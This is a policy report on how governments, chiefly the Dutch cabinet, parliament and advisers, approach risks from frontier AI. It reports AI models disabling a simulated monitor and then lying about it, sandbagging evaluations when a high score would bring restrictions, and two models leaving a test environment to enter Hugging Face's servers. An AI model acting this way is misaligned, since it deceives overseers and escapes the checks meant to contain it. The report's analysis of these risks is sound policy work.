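# How national governments can manage the risks of advanced AI: the Dutch proposals and those of other countries

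## The risks, and the points at which a government can act

The governance of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) consists of the laws, tests, permits and international agreements that states use to try to limit harm from the most capable AI systems. The field is young. ChatGPT, the chatbot that brought such systems to a mass public, was released in late 2022, and the European Union's AI Act entered into force in 2024. A few companies, most of them American or Chinese, build the systems, but people in almost every country use them, so most governments face risks from products whose makers they cannot inspect.

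The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reviews the research on these risks for governments, with advice from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. Its evidence stops before December 2025, and some of it is now out of date.

### The basic terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time. The models that qualify change quickly. In *AI #197*, from early December 2026, the blogger thezvi named GPT-6.2 Astra, from the American company OpenAI, as the latest.

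A model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights. Its developer sets them by training, in which a program works through huge amounts of text, images or other data and adjusts the numbers until the outputs improve. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that this takes. Regulators like this measure because a developer can estimate it before anyone knows what the model will be able to do. But developers now get much of their improvement by letting a finished model compute for longer on each question, and training compute does not include this. Clingendael, the Dutch institute for international relations, predicted in 2025 that risk classes based on compute would soon be useless. That is probably too strong. Bengio and colleagues find that more compute in initial training still yields better models, so training compute remains somewhat useful as a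 first filter.

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. Testers may give it exam questions on virology, for example, or pose as an attacker and try to get it to break its safety rules. Governments and companies rely on these tests when they make decisions about releasing a model, but the tests are less reliable than one would like. Models can increasingly tell a test from real use, and in some experiments they scored lower than usual after researchers told them that a high score would lead to restrictions. A worrying result is therefore more informative than a reassuring one, which may only mean that the testers missed something.

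An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run. Users can remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall it. With a closed model, customers send their questions to the developer's computers and never hold the weights. Internal deployment is a developer's own use of a model, before or without public release. The leading companies have internal systems more capable than anything they sell, and outsiders know little about how those companies use them.

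### Misuse, loss of control and dependence

Misuse means that a person uses a model to do harm, and most of the concern is about cyber attacks and biological weapons. The evidence on cyber attacks is solid. In an American competition, one AI system found 77 per cent of the flaws that the organisers had planted in real software. In November 2025 a developer reported that an attacker had used its models for 80 to 90 per cent of the work of an intrusion. Bengio and colleagues could not settle whether attackers or defenders gain more, because a defender can use the same skill to find a flaw and repair it first.

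The evidence on biological weapons is harder to interpret. OpenAI's o3, an old model by 2026, outperformed 94 per cent of specialists at troubleshooting virology laboratory procedures. But making a weapon also takes equipment, controlled materials and practical skill. Researchers try to measure how much a model helps through uplift studies, in which some participants can use a model and others only the internet. The early studies found little or no effect, but a later one found substantial help. All of them use harmless stand-ins for the real task, since the law and the weapons treaties restrict anything closer. Several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 without having shown that the models would help a novice make a weapon, because they could not rule it out.

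Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot reliably correct or stop it. Bengio and colleagues focus on severe cases, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible, and name three conditions for them: the system must be able to escape oversight, it must tend to use that ability, and people must have placed it where it can do damage. Some elements of this have appeared in laboratory tests, where models told to reach a goal "at all costs" have switched off a simulated monitoring system and then given false accounts of what they had done.

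Experts disagree widely about how likely the gravest outcomes are. Some consider human extinction plausible, while others think that AI systems will never acquire the necessary capabilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. They differ over how capable systems will become, how those systems will tend to behave and where people will use them, and no experiment can yet settle the disagreement. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged that existing systems lacked the capabilities for such outcomes, and they knew of no AI system that had carried out a real cyber attack from start to finish. In July, according to Infobae's *Stanford midió cinco años de inteligencia artificial* (2026), OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left a closed test environment and entered the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for publishing models, without anyone instructing them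 to. The incident fell far short of an irrecoverable loss of control, but it involved another company's real servers, whereas the earlier evidence came mostly from simulations.

Dependence on a few foreign suppliers is a less dramatic risk, but a more certain one for a country like the Netherlands. A small number of models already underlie applications in health care, finance and education, so a single fault can spread through all of them at once. A supplier or its government can also withdraw a model, delay it or attach conditions, and safety tests would not warn of this. Clingendael treats access to the newest AI as one of two main uncertainties for Dutch national security, and adds that foreign models may carry hidden vulnerabilities. Smith (2026), in *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream*, reports that the panel behind a long-running Stanford University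 study has a similar concern about who will own the leading systems and who will be able to use them.

### One model, from chip factory to incident

Suppose an American company wants to build a new frontier model and sell it in Europe. Governments could intervene at seven points along the way, though which government can act usually differs from one point to the next.

Governments can first act on the supply of chips used to build AI models. ASML, in the Dutch town of Veldhoven, makes the lithography machines that print the finest circuits on silicon. Manufacturers such as TSMC in Taiwan use these machines to produce processors designed by American firms, chiefly Nvidia. Export controls require a state's permission before listed goods, software or services go abroad, so the Dutch government can block exports of the machines and the American government can block exports of the processors.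 Because these controls apply years before a model exists, they can target a country or a buyer but can hardly target a dangerous model.

The data centre is the next point at which a government can act. Initial training uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised processors, which developers own or rent, for weeks or months. The state where the data centre is located controls land and grid connections, and could also require the owner to check who its customers are and report very large orders. This works as long as big training runs need big sites. Bengio and colleagues note that developers are learning to spread the work over several locations, which would make a run harder to detect.

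During training, the developer's home state has the most power to act. It can require the developer to notify it of a large training run, or go as far as licensing, which forbids an activity such as training or releasing a model until an authority has approved it. It could also set rules for the training data. Researchers have found that filtering this data can keep a model from acquiring dangerous biological knowledge, which is easier than removing the knowledge later. However, one check at this stage is not enough, because the developer then refines the model, connects it to tools and lets it reason for longer, and each step can add capabilities that the first check could not have detected.

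The company then deploys the finished model internally. Engineers may have it write code or do research on its successor, with broad access to the company's systems. Foreign governments have almost no influence at this point. The home government could require evaluations before internal use, send inspectors, require the company to protect the model's weights against theft, or protect employees who report a danger. An AI safety institute, a government body that tests advanced models and advises the state on their risks, can examine the model if the company cooperates or the law requires it to. The intrusion at Hugging Face shows that a model can cause harm before release, although most public debate concerns release itself. The intrusion resulted from a test, and one of the two models involved was not yet on the market.

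At release, other governments gain influence over the company, because it wants customers in their countries. They can set conditions for entering their markets, as the EU does for models trained with more than a set amount of compute. They could also ask for a safety case, which is a developer's documented argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A company that offers a closed model can begin with a few vetted customers and tighten the rules later. If it publishes the weights, release is the last point at which anyone can keep the model from spreading.

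Once a model is in use, nearly every state has policy tools of its own. It can prosecute people who misuse the model, and it can decide whether a hospital or grid operator may let an AI system act without human approval and what that system may access. It can also strengthen barriers outside the model, such as by requiring suppliers of synthetic DNA to screen their orders. Clingendael argues that the real risk lies in how governments, companies and citizens embed AI in society rather than in AI itself. That view fits dependence and everyday failures well, but it fits the Hugging Face intrusion poorly because no user had embedded anything.

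The last point at which the affected state can act is when an incident occurs. It can send in its police and cyber security agency, and it may have a law that requires the developer to report what happened. An order to restrict the model or take it offline works only if the courts can enforce it against someone, and there may be no such person when thousands of copies of an open-weight model are in circulation.

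### From information to prohibition

The instruments differ in how much they restrict a developer. The table orders them from the lightest to the heaviest.

| What the government does | Example | What the developer may still do |
|---|---|---|
| Gathers information | An AI safety institute evaluates a model before release | Everything it could do before |
| Imposes duties | A law requires companies to report serious incidents | Train and release without asking, as long as it meets the duties |
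| Requires permission | An authority licenses training runs above a compute limit | Only what the authority has approved |
| Forbids | A law bans the release of weights above a certain level of capability | Everything outside the ban |

In practice the steps overlap. A reporting duty with heavy fines may burden a company more than a licence that the authority always grants. The big step is from duties to permission, because the burden of proof shifts from the state to the company. Under a duty, the state has to show that the company broke a rule, whereas under a licence the company has to show that its model is safe enough. Nobody knows how to do that with the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. Bengio and colleagues write that computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantified assurance that a model will avoid a specific harmful behaviour. An authority that insisted on such proof would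 in effect impose a ban, and one that accepted less would have little to guide it in deciding how much assurance is enough.

This is a reason to begin by gathering information, as most governments have. Bengio and colleagues call the underlying problem the evidence dilemma. Acting early may lock in measures that do not work, but waiting for firm evidence may leave the population exposed. Tests and incident reports ease the dilemma but do not remove it. Major laws take years and the best models improve from month to month, so if a parliament starts drafting only once the evidence is in, companies will have replaced the models in question by the time the law passes.

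### What a state can reach

Close to two thirds of the notable AI models released in 2024 came from the United States and about a quarter from China, according to figures that Bengio and colleagues cite. Those figures are two years old and include models below the frontier, but the Stanford panel found in 2026 that frontier development was still concentrated among a few American and Chinese actors.

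The United States can therefore act at almost every point. Its courts and agencies have authority over most of the leading developers, the main chip designer and the largest cloud companies. It depends on other countries only for lithography machines and much of the chip production. China has authority over its own developers and a huge home market, but its access to the most advanced chips and machines depends partly on foreign governments. Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, have also published strong open-weight models, which no one can take back.

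The United Kingdom and France fall in between. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London and an American parent, so the British government could regulate the company's work in Britain, but the company could move that work elsewhere. The government's AI Security Institute also has staff who know how to test frontier models. France has Mistral, Europe's best-known model developer, and applies the same EU rules as other member states. Clingendael counts France among the states that see AI as a strategic race, which gives the French government a reason to treat Mistral leniently.

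That reason not to act is stronger for the United States and China, the countries with the most power over AI developers. A state that hosts developers can restrict them directly, but it stands to lose revenue, jobs and military advantage if its rivals do not do the same.

The Netherlands has no frontier AI developer to protect or command. Its only worldwide influence is through ASML, which makes chipmaking machines and so sits at the very start of the AI supply chain. It has no direct authority over foreign training runs or internal deployment. When a model is released, it acts mainly through EU law, and after that it can act freely only over the use of AI in its own hospitals, banks and ministries. If a country in this position adopts stricter rules, a developer may decide not to offer its model there, a risk that the developer's host state does not face. Limits on open-weight models would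 make misuse harder, but they would also take away models that a country without a developer could run on its own computers if a foreign supplier cut it off.

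## What the Dutch government has proposed and what it has rejected

The Netherlands has few direct powers over foreign developers, so much of its policy consists of positions it takes in Brussels, in other international talks and in parliament. The cabinet (the ministers and state secretaries) has set out these positions in letters, answers to MPs, a strategy and a vision. In some passages it records a decision, but more often it states an aim, usually without a date. Where it writes that it "explores" (*verkent*) or "investigates" (*onderzoekt*) something, it commits itself only to a study. When it last wrote about a Dutch AI safety institute and international rules for computing power, the two ideas that bear most directly on frontier models, it was still at that stage.

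### The security services' assessment of 2024

The risks of AI came up in parliament within months of ChatGPT's release. *Vragen van het lid Leijten* (Leijten and Van Huffelen, 2023), an exchange between Leijten, then an MP, and Van Huffelen, then a state secretary, dealt with a warning from hundreds of prominent people in technology that too little attention was going to the ways AI might disrupt society. In January 2024 the cabinet published a vision on generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. Its broad principles were that the technology should be safe and fair, serve human well-being and autonomy, and contribute to sustainability and prosperity. The cabinet still treats the document as one of the foundations of its policy, but the principles give little guidance on what to do if a developer loses control of a model.

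In December 2024 the general intelligence and security service (AIVD), its military counterpart (MIVD) and the national coordinator for counterterrorism and security (NCTV) looked at the matter more directly in a joint analysis. *Versterkte dreigingen in een wereld vol kunstmatige intelligentie* (AIVD, MIVD and NCTV, 2024) covers AI in warfare, hackers' use of language models, and dependence on large technology companies and on the countries that supply AI. It also considers AI that operates autonomously and could gain control over people. The three bodies judged that this was "for the time being" no threat to national security, and that the chance of it affecting national security was very small. They expected that malicious people who deliberately use AI would largely determine its influence over the following years.

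In September 2026, Senator Nicolaï of the Party for the Animals quoted these passages back to the cabinet (*Vragen van het lid Nicolaï*, 2026). The senator asked whether the intrusion at Hugging Face and the other incidents of that year were reason to revise them.

They are a reason to revise part of the assessment. No malicious person was behind the intrusion, which counts against the services' expectation about where danger would come from. The intrusion does not refute their main conclusion, which was hedged and concerned AI that gains control over people. Criminals and hostile states may well still cause most of the harm, but a service that looks mainly for hostile intent will be slow to notice an incident that has none. Nicolaï's other question was therefore at least as important. The senator asked which Dutch and European bodies may detect, investigate and, if necessary, immediately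 end a threat from a private company's system when no hostile person or state is behind it, and under which laws.

The head of the AIVD, Simone Smit, has since moved some way from the 2024 position. In October 2026 she told a podcast of the Clingendael institute that AI offers enormous opportunities but is also a threat that her service investigates, and that it may even be a threat in its own right, according to Metro's *AIVD-baas waarschuwt voor AI als eigenstandige dreiging* (2026). Until then, the services had warned about AI chiefly as an aid to attackers. But this was a podcast remark, qualified with a "perhaps", from the head of one of the three bodies, and Smit gave no new estimate to compare with the "very small" chance of 2024.

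### No single scenario and no threshold

Every year a parliamentary committee invites a group of people aged 18 to 29 to question the cabinet on the basis of the national budget, as the news site Security.NL explains in *Staatssecretaris*. One such group asked what the government would do if AI became smarter than people, and at what point it would stop further development or regulate it more. Aerdts, the state secretary for the digital economy and sovereignty, who coordinates the cabinet's AI policy, replied on 16 June 2026 in *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Economische Zaken en Klimaat*.

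In her answer, Aerdts expects AI to improve step by step and to outperform many people at more and more tasks. She expects its effect on the economy and society to grow gradually but steadily, in forms that nobody can foresee exactly. The cabinet therefore does not plan for a single scenario. It wants to use the opportunities and reduce the risks, follow developments closely, and base its decisions on the effects that appear. For regulation it relies mainly on the EU AI Act, which bans some AI systems because their risk is unacceptable and requires the providers of the most capable general models to evaluate and reduce systemic risks. The EU can also adapt the risk categories later. But Aerdts states that there is no threshold at which AI development is forbidden.

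That last statement is mainly a correct description of the law, and it does not rule out a future threshold. But the young people wanted to know what threshold the cabinet itself would set, and Aerdts neither proposed one nor named a development that would make her want one.

The cabinet claims to plan for no single scenario, but its expectations about work depend on change being gradual. Aerdts writes that earlier automation did not reduce total employment and that the number of jobs in the Netherlands is at a record high, so the cabinet does not expect a structural rise in unemployment. She adds that much is uncertain and that the cabinet wants to monitor AI so that it can adjust in time. From 2028 it will make a recurring 100 million euros available for lifelong learning, part of which may go to training in AI. These measures are sensible if change is slow, but the letter contains no equivalent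 for fast change, such as a sudden loss of jobs in one sector or a serious incident with a new model.

The young people also asked whether dependence on American AI companies limits the government's willingness or ability to regulate. Aerdts answered that it does not, and cited the AI Act as proof, since it applies to every system that companies put on the EU market, wherever they developed it. The Act shows that the EU could pass a law, but it is weaker evidence that the law will be enforced against a supplier whose products Dutch hospitals and ministries have come to need. Aerdts seems aware of this, because in the same answer she calls it important that nobody can use access to AI to put pressure on the Netherlands and the EU. The day after her letter, two MPs submitted questions about the worldwide switch-off of two models from the American developer Anthropic. Aerdts (2026) answered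 them at the end of August in *Beantwoording Kamervragen over het wereldwijd uitschakelen van Anthropic's Fable- en Mythos-modellen*.

Dutch enforcement of the Act was not ready either. In April, the cabinet put a bill on national supervision out for consultation (Rijksoverheid, *Kabinet zet stap met toezicht op Europese AI-regels*, 2026). In June, according to Security.NL, Aerdts told MPs that the country was in a "vacuum" because part of the law already applied but the Netherlands had not yet appointed the supervisors.

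### The international strategy of July 2026

On 3 July 2026, Aerdts and the ministers for foreign affairs and foreign trade sent parliament an international AI strategy. In its English announcement, the government describes three lines of action. The first is targeted diplomacy, which means pressing for workable European AI rules in Brussels and working elsewhere through diplomats who know more about AI. The second is building new coalitions with like-minded countries to protect shared values, prevent misuse and strengthen innovation. The third is expanding European AI capacity and infrastructure and improving shared knowledge of AI's opportunities and risks.

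The strategy is structured differently from the announcement. In *De Nederlandse Internationale AI-Strategie*, from Rijksoverheid (the Dutch central government), the cabinet sets three aims: competitiveness, sovereignty, and the responsible and safe use of AI. Each aim has four action lines, which are more specific than the announcement.

Much of the strategy concerns economic strength and access. The cabinet wants to help Dutch AI companies sell abroad, build up European computing infrastructure and secure access to the most advanced models. It considers full independence neither feasible nor desirable. It would reduce the riskiest dependencies and keep or build strength in areas where others depend on the Netherlands, above all the chip industry. This is a realistic view of the country's position, but it also means that the cabinet wants to keep buying from the companies whose models it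 regards as a source of risk.

The strategy lists a fairly wide range of risks: cyber attacks and disinformation, systems that make mistakes or behave unpredictably, changes in warfare, the energy use of data centres, the erosion of human autonomy, and the concentration of power in a few companies. Loss of control is not a separate category, although the cabinet cites the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which discusses it at length. The closest the strategy comes is "unpredictable behaviour".

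Three of the twelve action lines matter most for frontier models. Under the first, the cabinet will use export controls on AI applications with both civil and military uses, checks on foreign investment, and protection against the loss of sensitive knowledge. It is also exploring, with like-minded countries, additional international oversight of powerful AI infrastructure, including compute governance (rules for who may use large amounts of computing power and for what). The stated purpose is to limit misuse and escalation. This oversight is the most promising idea in the strategy, because ASML gives the Netherlands significant influence in this area. But the cabinet describes the chip industry as a source of economic and diplomatic advantage and does not propose attaching any safety conditions to that advantage.

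Under another action line, the Netherlands will seek to join the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, through which governments cooperate on testing AI, and will explore creating a Dutch safety institute. Under a further line, the cabinet commits to working for international agreements on safe development, access, transparency and crisis response. The text does not specify which states should sign them or what developers would have to do.

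The cabinet acknowledges that AI develops faster than states can reach agreements, that the forums for such agreements have multiplied and overlap, and that the main players want different things. It therefore intends to concentrate on a few coalitions and to use the Dutch chairmanship of the Council of Europe in 2027 and EU presidency in 2029. In 2023 the Netherlands started an international process on the responsible military use of AI, known as REAIM, and in 2024 it introduced the first United Nations resolution on the subject. These cases show that a small state can put a subject on the agenda, but not that it can get the largest powers to accept limits. The strategy contains no similar Dutch initiative for frontier models.

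The timetable is slow as well. The cabinet will report to parliament on the strategy every two years, so the first report would come around the summer of 2028. It promises to monitor the technology in the meantime and take new developments into account. But only two years passed between the AI Act's entry into force and the intrusion at Hugging Face, and a parliament that relied on these reports would learn of such changes late.

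### No ban on superintelligence

In September 2026 the discussion turned to superintelligence, AI that would far surpass people in almost all intellectual work. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, had left Anthropic and written on X that the companies were racing towards a self-improving superintelligence and gambling with people's lives. According to EenVandaag's *Verliezen we de controle over AI* (2026), colleagues replied by putting the chance that AI could wipe out all people within ten years at more than 10 per cent. Such figures are personal estimates, useful mainly as a sign of what insiders fear.

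The Dutch cabinet sees no merit in a ban on superintelligent AI, but it acknowledges the concerns and does not rule out that the technology's rapid development could eventually lead to risks that disrupt society. Aerdts set out this position on 26 October, also on behalf of the minister of justice and security, in *Antwoord op vragen van het lid Stoffer over de veiligheidsrisico's* (2026). Cedar News reported it the same day in *Kabinet ziet niets in verbod op superintelligente AI* (2026). Aerdts was answering written questions submitted on 10 September by Chris Stoffer, an MP for the SGP, a small orthodox Protestant party. At the end of September she had told parliament that the reply would be late because several ministries had to agree on it (Aerdts, *Uitstel beantwoording vragen van het lid Stoffer over de veiligheidsrisico's*, 2026).

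A government can, without contradiction, think a danger is possible and still consider a ban the wrong remedy, but it needs to argue why. The cabinet's June letter contains several considerations against a ban.

The most important of these is uncertainty. The cabinet in effect resolves the evidence dilemma by choosing to watch and adjust. This works well for harm that builds up slowly and can be repaired by a government, such as unfair selection software or a shift in the labour market, but badly for harm that comes suddenly or cannot be undone. In June the cabinet said it would decide based on the effects that appear, but for the risks it conceded in October, the first clear effect could come too late. Uncertainty alone is therefore not enough to justify this approach. The cabinet would also have to show that there will be usable warning signs and that someone in government will recognise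 them.

The cabinet can also argue that the AI Act already covers the risk, but the Act only requires developers to manage systemic risks and sets no level at which a risk is too large to proceed. The cabinet does not object to all bans. It supports a law that forbids manipulative AI practices and the mass collection of facial images for biometric databases. Unlike these bans on particular practices, a ban on superintelligence would cover a capability that no system yet has. Scientists have no agreed test for superintelligence, so a supervisor could not recognise it as readily as a database of faces. This is probably the best practical argument against a ban that uses the word without defining it. The argument is weaker against a limit on something measurable, and legislators could in principle forbid training above a very large amount of compute, though compute is an imperfect measure.

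The cabinet's economic aims also matter. In June Aerdts wrote that the Netherlands should become a leader in responsible AI innovation, and the cabinet hopes that AI will help with large social problems. But most of the uses it has in mind are ordinary ones in business, health care and public services, which a ban on superintelligence would not have to affect. A ban would do more economic harm if it could only work by slowing all frontier development, because Dutch users would then wait longer for better models. People disagree about how far superintelligence can be banned without slowing other frontier development, and a cabinet that rejects a ban on economic grounds should say which kind of ban it means.

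The Netherlands also has no frontier developer for a ban to restrain. This is a nearly decisive objection to a purely national ban, but not to Dutch support for a European or worldwide one. Those who want a ban know this. The Tweede Kamer's *Initiatiefnota*, a memorandum put before the House of Representatives in June 2026, asks for a worldwide coalition as well as a ban. The cabinet would also find it awkward to claim to be powerless, because it told the young people in the same month that dependence on American companies does not stop the Netherlands and the EU from regulating AI.

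The refusal is defensible for now, mainly because nobody has worked out how states would define a ban and check compliance. It would be more convincing if the cabinet named what could change its mind, which might be an incident in which a developer cannot regain control of a model for some time, or test results that several institutes agree on. Such a list would commit the cabinet to very little, and parliament could use it to judge whether the cabinet was "adjusting in time".

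The question returned within a day. On 27 October, El Boujdaini (2026, *Het bericht 'Anthropic waarschuwt richting beursgang dat AI veiligheidsprobleem voor wereld kan*), an MP for the social-liberal party D66, submitted oral questions to Aerdts about Anthropic's own warning, ahead of its stock market listing, that AI could become a security problem for the world. Much Dutch policy on frontier models takes shape as a reply to the news. Stoffer waited 46 days for a reply, the MPs who had asked about the switched-off models waited 75, and Leijten waited 89 in 2023.

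### The November vision and a possible safety institute

On 6 November 2026 the cabinet published a broader document, Rijksoverheid's *Kabinetsvisie op Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In the accompanying letter, the cabinet describes a "rapid and disruptive" development that could profoundly change society, the economy and national security, and says this change is already well under way. In June it had still described the effects as gradual and steady. The council of ministers has approved the vision, so it sets the course for the whole cabinet, and each ministry now has to work it out in its own field.

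The vision has three pillars, according to Rijksoverheid's announcement. The first is responsible development and application. The cabinet wants Dutch AI companies to grow more easily, smaller firms to use AI more, and public bodies to buy it together. The second pillar combines access to advanced AI with security. The cabinet wants the Netherlands to keep access to the best technology, and will determine what the country and Europe must control themselves and where cooperation with reliable partners is enough. The security risks the cabinet names are more advanced cyber attacks, disinformation, foreign influence and dependence on a small number of foreign companies. The third pillar is to steer the transition in line with public values through the AI Act, supervised experiments, education, and an agreement with the media on reliable information and AI's use of journalism.

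In the announcement, Aerdts asks where the Netherlands wants to lead and where it draws limits. The only specific limits the announcement then mentions are those of the AI Act, which was already law.

The table sorts the main points of the June, July, October and November documents by how far the cabinet has committed itself.

| Subject | Status | What the cabinet has said about it |
|---|---|---|
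| General course on AI | Decided | Ministries work out the vision in their own fields |
| Ban on superintelligent AI | Rejected | Risks that disrupt society remain possible |
| AI infrastructure and computing power for the Netherlands | Intended | A detailed plan follows in early 2027 |
| Membership of the international evaluation network | Intended | No date given |
| International agreements on safe development and crisis response | Intended | A progress report every two years |
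| International governance of computing power | Under study | Together with like-minded countries |
| More active Dutch role in technical standards for AI | Under study | Together with like-minded countries |
| Dutch AI safety institute | Under study | It could help to recognise new risks in time |

The safety institute deserves the most attention because the cabinet's general approach is to watch and adjust, which requires people who can judge what a new model does. In July the cabinet wrote that it was exploring whether an institute was desirable and feasible, and that it would take into account the bodies that already advise it on AI. In November it was still investigating whether to set one up, but it had by then said the purpose would be to recognise new risks in time and help deal with them.

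Outside the government, the Delta Institute is developing an "AI Impact and Safety Institute" that would inform politicians about the effects of AI on society. The Delta Institute is also carrying out parts of the AI Deltaplan, a national investment plan for AI. Aerdts reported this in her June letter and added that the national budget contains no money for carrying out the Deltaplan. Despite its similar name, the proposed institute would do different work from an AI safety institute that examines frontier models for dangerous capabilities. Informing politicians about social effects takes researchers who can read studies and speak to users, whereas examining frontier models takes engineers, computing power, secure premises and access to the models.

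The cabinet's caution about existing bodies is reasonable up to a point. The Netherlands is small, few people can test frontier models, and a second-rate copy of the British institute would add little. But membership of the evaluation network will be of limited use if the country has no testers to send, and foreign institutes have no particular reason to examine how a model behaves in Dutch hospitals or on the Dutch power grid. A modest institute that tested models for Dutch uses and checked the findings of others would address both concerns. The cabinet has not yet said whether it is considering this, who would pay for it, or when the study will end.

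## What Dutch members of parliament and advisers have asked for

MPs, the government's foreign-policy advisers, a research institute and a group of AI experts have proposed alternatives to the cabinet's plan to watch and adjust. Their proposals range from a worldwide ban on dangerous AI to temporary exemptions from existing rules. The cabinet usually agrees with their description of the problem but is slower to adopt their remedies.

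### The Dassen memorandum

*Initiatiefnota van het lid Dassen over kunstmatige intelligentie* goes furthest of the alternatives. This June 2026 memorandum by Laurens Dassen, an MP for Volt, a small party that campaigns in several European countries, asks for a worldwide coalition and a ban. MPs use an initiative memorandum, which is not a bill, to describe a problem and ask the House of Representatives to back a list of requests to the cabinet. Dassen's memorandum contains seventeen requests.

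Dassen believes that parliament has neglected AI, and cites a count of motions up to 15 May 2026 as evidence. Motions are non-binding requests to the cabinet. MPs submitted the first three on AI in 2022, out of 5,010 motions that year, and have since submitted about 25 a year. Of the 69 AI motions, 40 dealt mainly with opportunities, and seven of those called for looser rules. The other 29 expressed concern, but only eight called for regulation. Over the same period, MPs submitted 916 motions on asylum. The count understates MPs' interest in AI because it leaves out written questions, which they used a great deal in 2026, but they do appear to have asked the cabinet to do little about AI.

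The central request is for international limits. Dassen wants the cabinet to start with a coalition of middle-sized countries, because they are not competing for the lead in AI and have less to lose from restraint. The members would agree on what developers may not build and keep forbidden systems out of their markets. They would then try to bring in the United States and China, ideally under a treaty modelled on the one against nuclear proliferation. This would suit the Netherlands, which has no frontier developer, better than a national ban, because the coalition's power would come from controlling access to its customers. Those customers would, however, have to do without any model the coalition rejected.

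The definition is the weak point of Dassen's request, as with a ban on superintelligence. He would ban AI that poses too great a risk to human dignity, but leaves the coalition to decide when a risk is too great. MPs would therefore vote on the request before anyone knows which AI it would ban.

Dassen recognises that states will limit themselves only if they can check on each other. He therefore wants the government to begin research with ASML into ways of verifying how AI chips are used. His suggestions include registers of who owns advanced chips, export rules with verification conditions, sensors in data centres, and security functions inside the chips. ASML is a sensible partner because no other company makes the most advanced lithography machines, but most of these measures would also require Nvidia, TSMC and the countries hosting the data centres to cooperate.

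Other requests aim at the companies themselves:

- **Criminal liability.** Dassen wants the gravest breaches of AI rules in the Economic Offences Act, so that prosecutors can charge executives and developers personally. He argues that large companies treat fines as a business expense.
- **Compulsory insurance.** AI companies active in the Netherlands would need cover, and insurers would demand safety tests and reports in return. This could work for common failures. For a rare disaster, insurers have no past losses from which to calculate a premium.
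- **Public seats on boards.** Government and citizens would share a seat on the boards of the largest technology companies active in the country, and the state would take a "golden share" in AI companies it supports. Dassen would do the first by amending Dutch company law, but that law governs companies set up under it. It might reach an American firm's Dutch subsidiary, and hardly the parent.

Dassen also asks for an independent council of AI experts from science, business and society to advise the government on technical trends, legal risks, economic opportunities and how to attract talent. He says the idea already has broad support in the House.

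The cabinet answered on 25 September 2026 in *Reactie op de initiatiefnota ‘Hoe de politiek richting moet geven aan AI’* (2026). It agreed with Dassen that the effects of AI on the economy and society will keep growing, and said it was important to use the opportunities while keeping control of those effects. The reply came after the summer in which Dassen had wanted European leaders to hold an emergency summit on AI.

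| What Dassen asks for | Where the cabinet stands |
|---|---|
| A ban on AI that endangers human dignity | It supports the AI Act's bans on particular practices, but rejected a ban on superintelligent AI in October |
| A coalition of middle-sized countries and a non-proliferation treaty | It seeks coalitions with like-minded countries and agreements on safe development |
| Verification of how AI chips are used | It is studying international oversight of computing power |
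| Only European AI in critical government services | It wants less dependence, but accepts reliable partners outside Europe |
| Public money for a European AI "gigafactory", a very large shared computing site | It declined to commit any |

On the last point, the cabinet wrote that the budget had no room for the commitments required, and that it preferred gigafactories paid for entirely by the market. Dassen sees this as proof that the cabinet lacks urgency. According to IO+'s *Dutch government charts its own AI course with €120 million* (2026), the government has since set aside 120 million euros, available from 2027, for a European AI project to develop technology and infrastructure.

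The House can turn any of the seventeen requests into a motion. Dassen expects the House to deal with the AI Act in early 2027, when he could press his demands for a stricter version.

### What motions have achieved

Dassen has reason to doubt that a motion will be enough. In 2023 his party proposed a motion asking for an analysis of AI's effects on the work of each ministry. Mark Rutte, then prime minister, called this too bureaucratic. The House adopted the motion anyway, but Dassen says the cabinet answered it with one general letter.

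A motion by the MP Six Dijkstra and others, which the House adopted on 14 May 2024, had more effect. According to the Advisory Council on International Affairs (AIV, 2025), which advises the government and parliament on foreign policy, the motion concerned an international AI strategy that would use diplomacy to counter the development and use of disruptive autonomous systems around the world. The cabinet promised a strategy in response and published it in July 2026. The strategy keeps little of the motion's original aim beyond a promise to seek agreements on safe development.

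Many motions are not about limiting AI. In a typical one, the MPs Kathmann and Patijn asked for plans by the end of 2026 that would set out how particular sectors can make valuable use of AI. The motion appears in *Mededeling Apply AI-strategie*, the record of a debate on the EU's plan to spread the use of AI.

### The foreign-policy advisers

The AIV sent its own advice to the foreign minister on 17 June 2025. The advice is about democracy and the power of a handful of mostly American companies, though the AIV also mentions that some experts see AI as a threat to the existence of humanity. It cites Romania as an important case. The country's constitutional court annulled the first round of a presidential election in 2024 after the security services reported large-scale manipulation with digital technology and AI. The AIV adds that European legal experts who examined the case did not identify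 AI as the decisive factor.

The council made five recommendations. In its response of 12 December 2025, the previous cabinet (2025) endorsed the council's analysis in full and mostly listed measures it was already taking.

The first recommendation was to keep the existing EU rules for AI and large platforms, make sure that they work, and support European companies at the same time. The AIV calls the choice between regulation and innovation a false one. The cabinet agreed with the recommendation, but it also asked for simpler European rules and supported efforts to present Europe as a place that invests in trustworthy AI "instead of" one that restricts it by regulation. Simplifying a law need not weaken it, and the cabinet said that the purpose of the rules must be preserved. But the words "instead of" imply the same choice between regulation and innovation that the AIV had rejected.

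The AIV also wanted the Netherlands to lead a group of European countries, with France and Germany in particular, in building an alternative to American AI. The cabinet saw opportunities for this and pointed to existing pacts with both countries. It was also exploring cooperation with Britain, Canada, South Korea and Japan, while calling it essential to work with the United States.

The AIV also recommended one clear Dutch policy at home and abroad. It noted that responsibility for AI was spread over several ministries, and wanted a single point of contact for international cooperation. The cabinet replied that its existing strategies already showed a coherent vision, and named five of them. It mentioned working groups between ministries and a centre for AI expertise, but no single point of contact. The present cabinet has moved closer to the advice by making Aerdts responsible for coordinating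 AI policy.

The fourth recommendation matters most for frontier models. The AIV asked the Netherlands to take the lead in several international forums and to work there on eliminating the most harmful forms of AI. The cabinet described a long record, including early tests of a Council of Europe method for assessing AI systems and chairing a UN group on autonomous weapons, but did not name a form of AI that it wanted to eliminate. It also conceded that the prospects for international rules on military AI are limited because some powers care little about them. The cabinet agreed with the last recommendation, closer cooperation with countries in the global South, and again listed projects.

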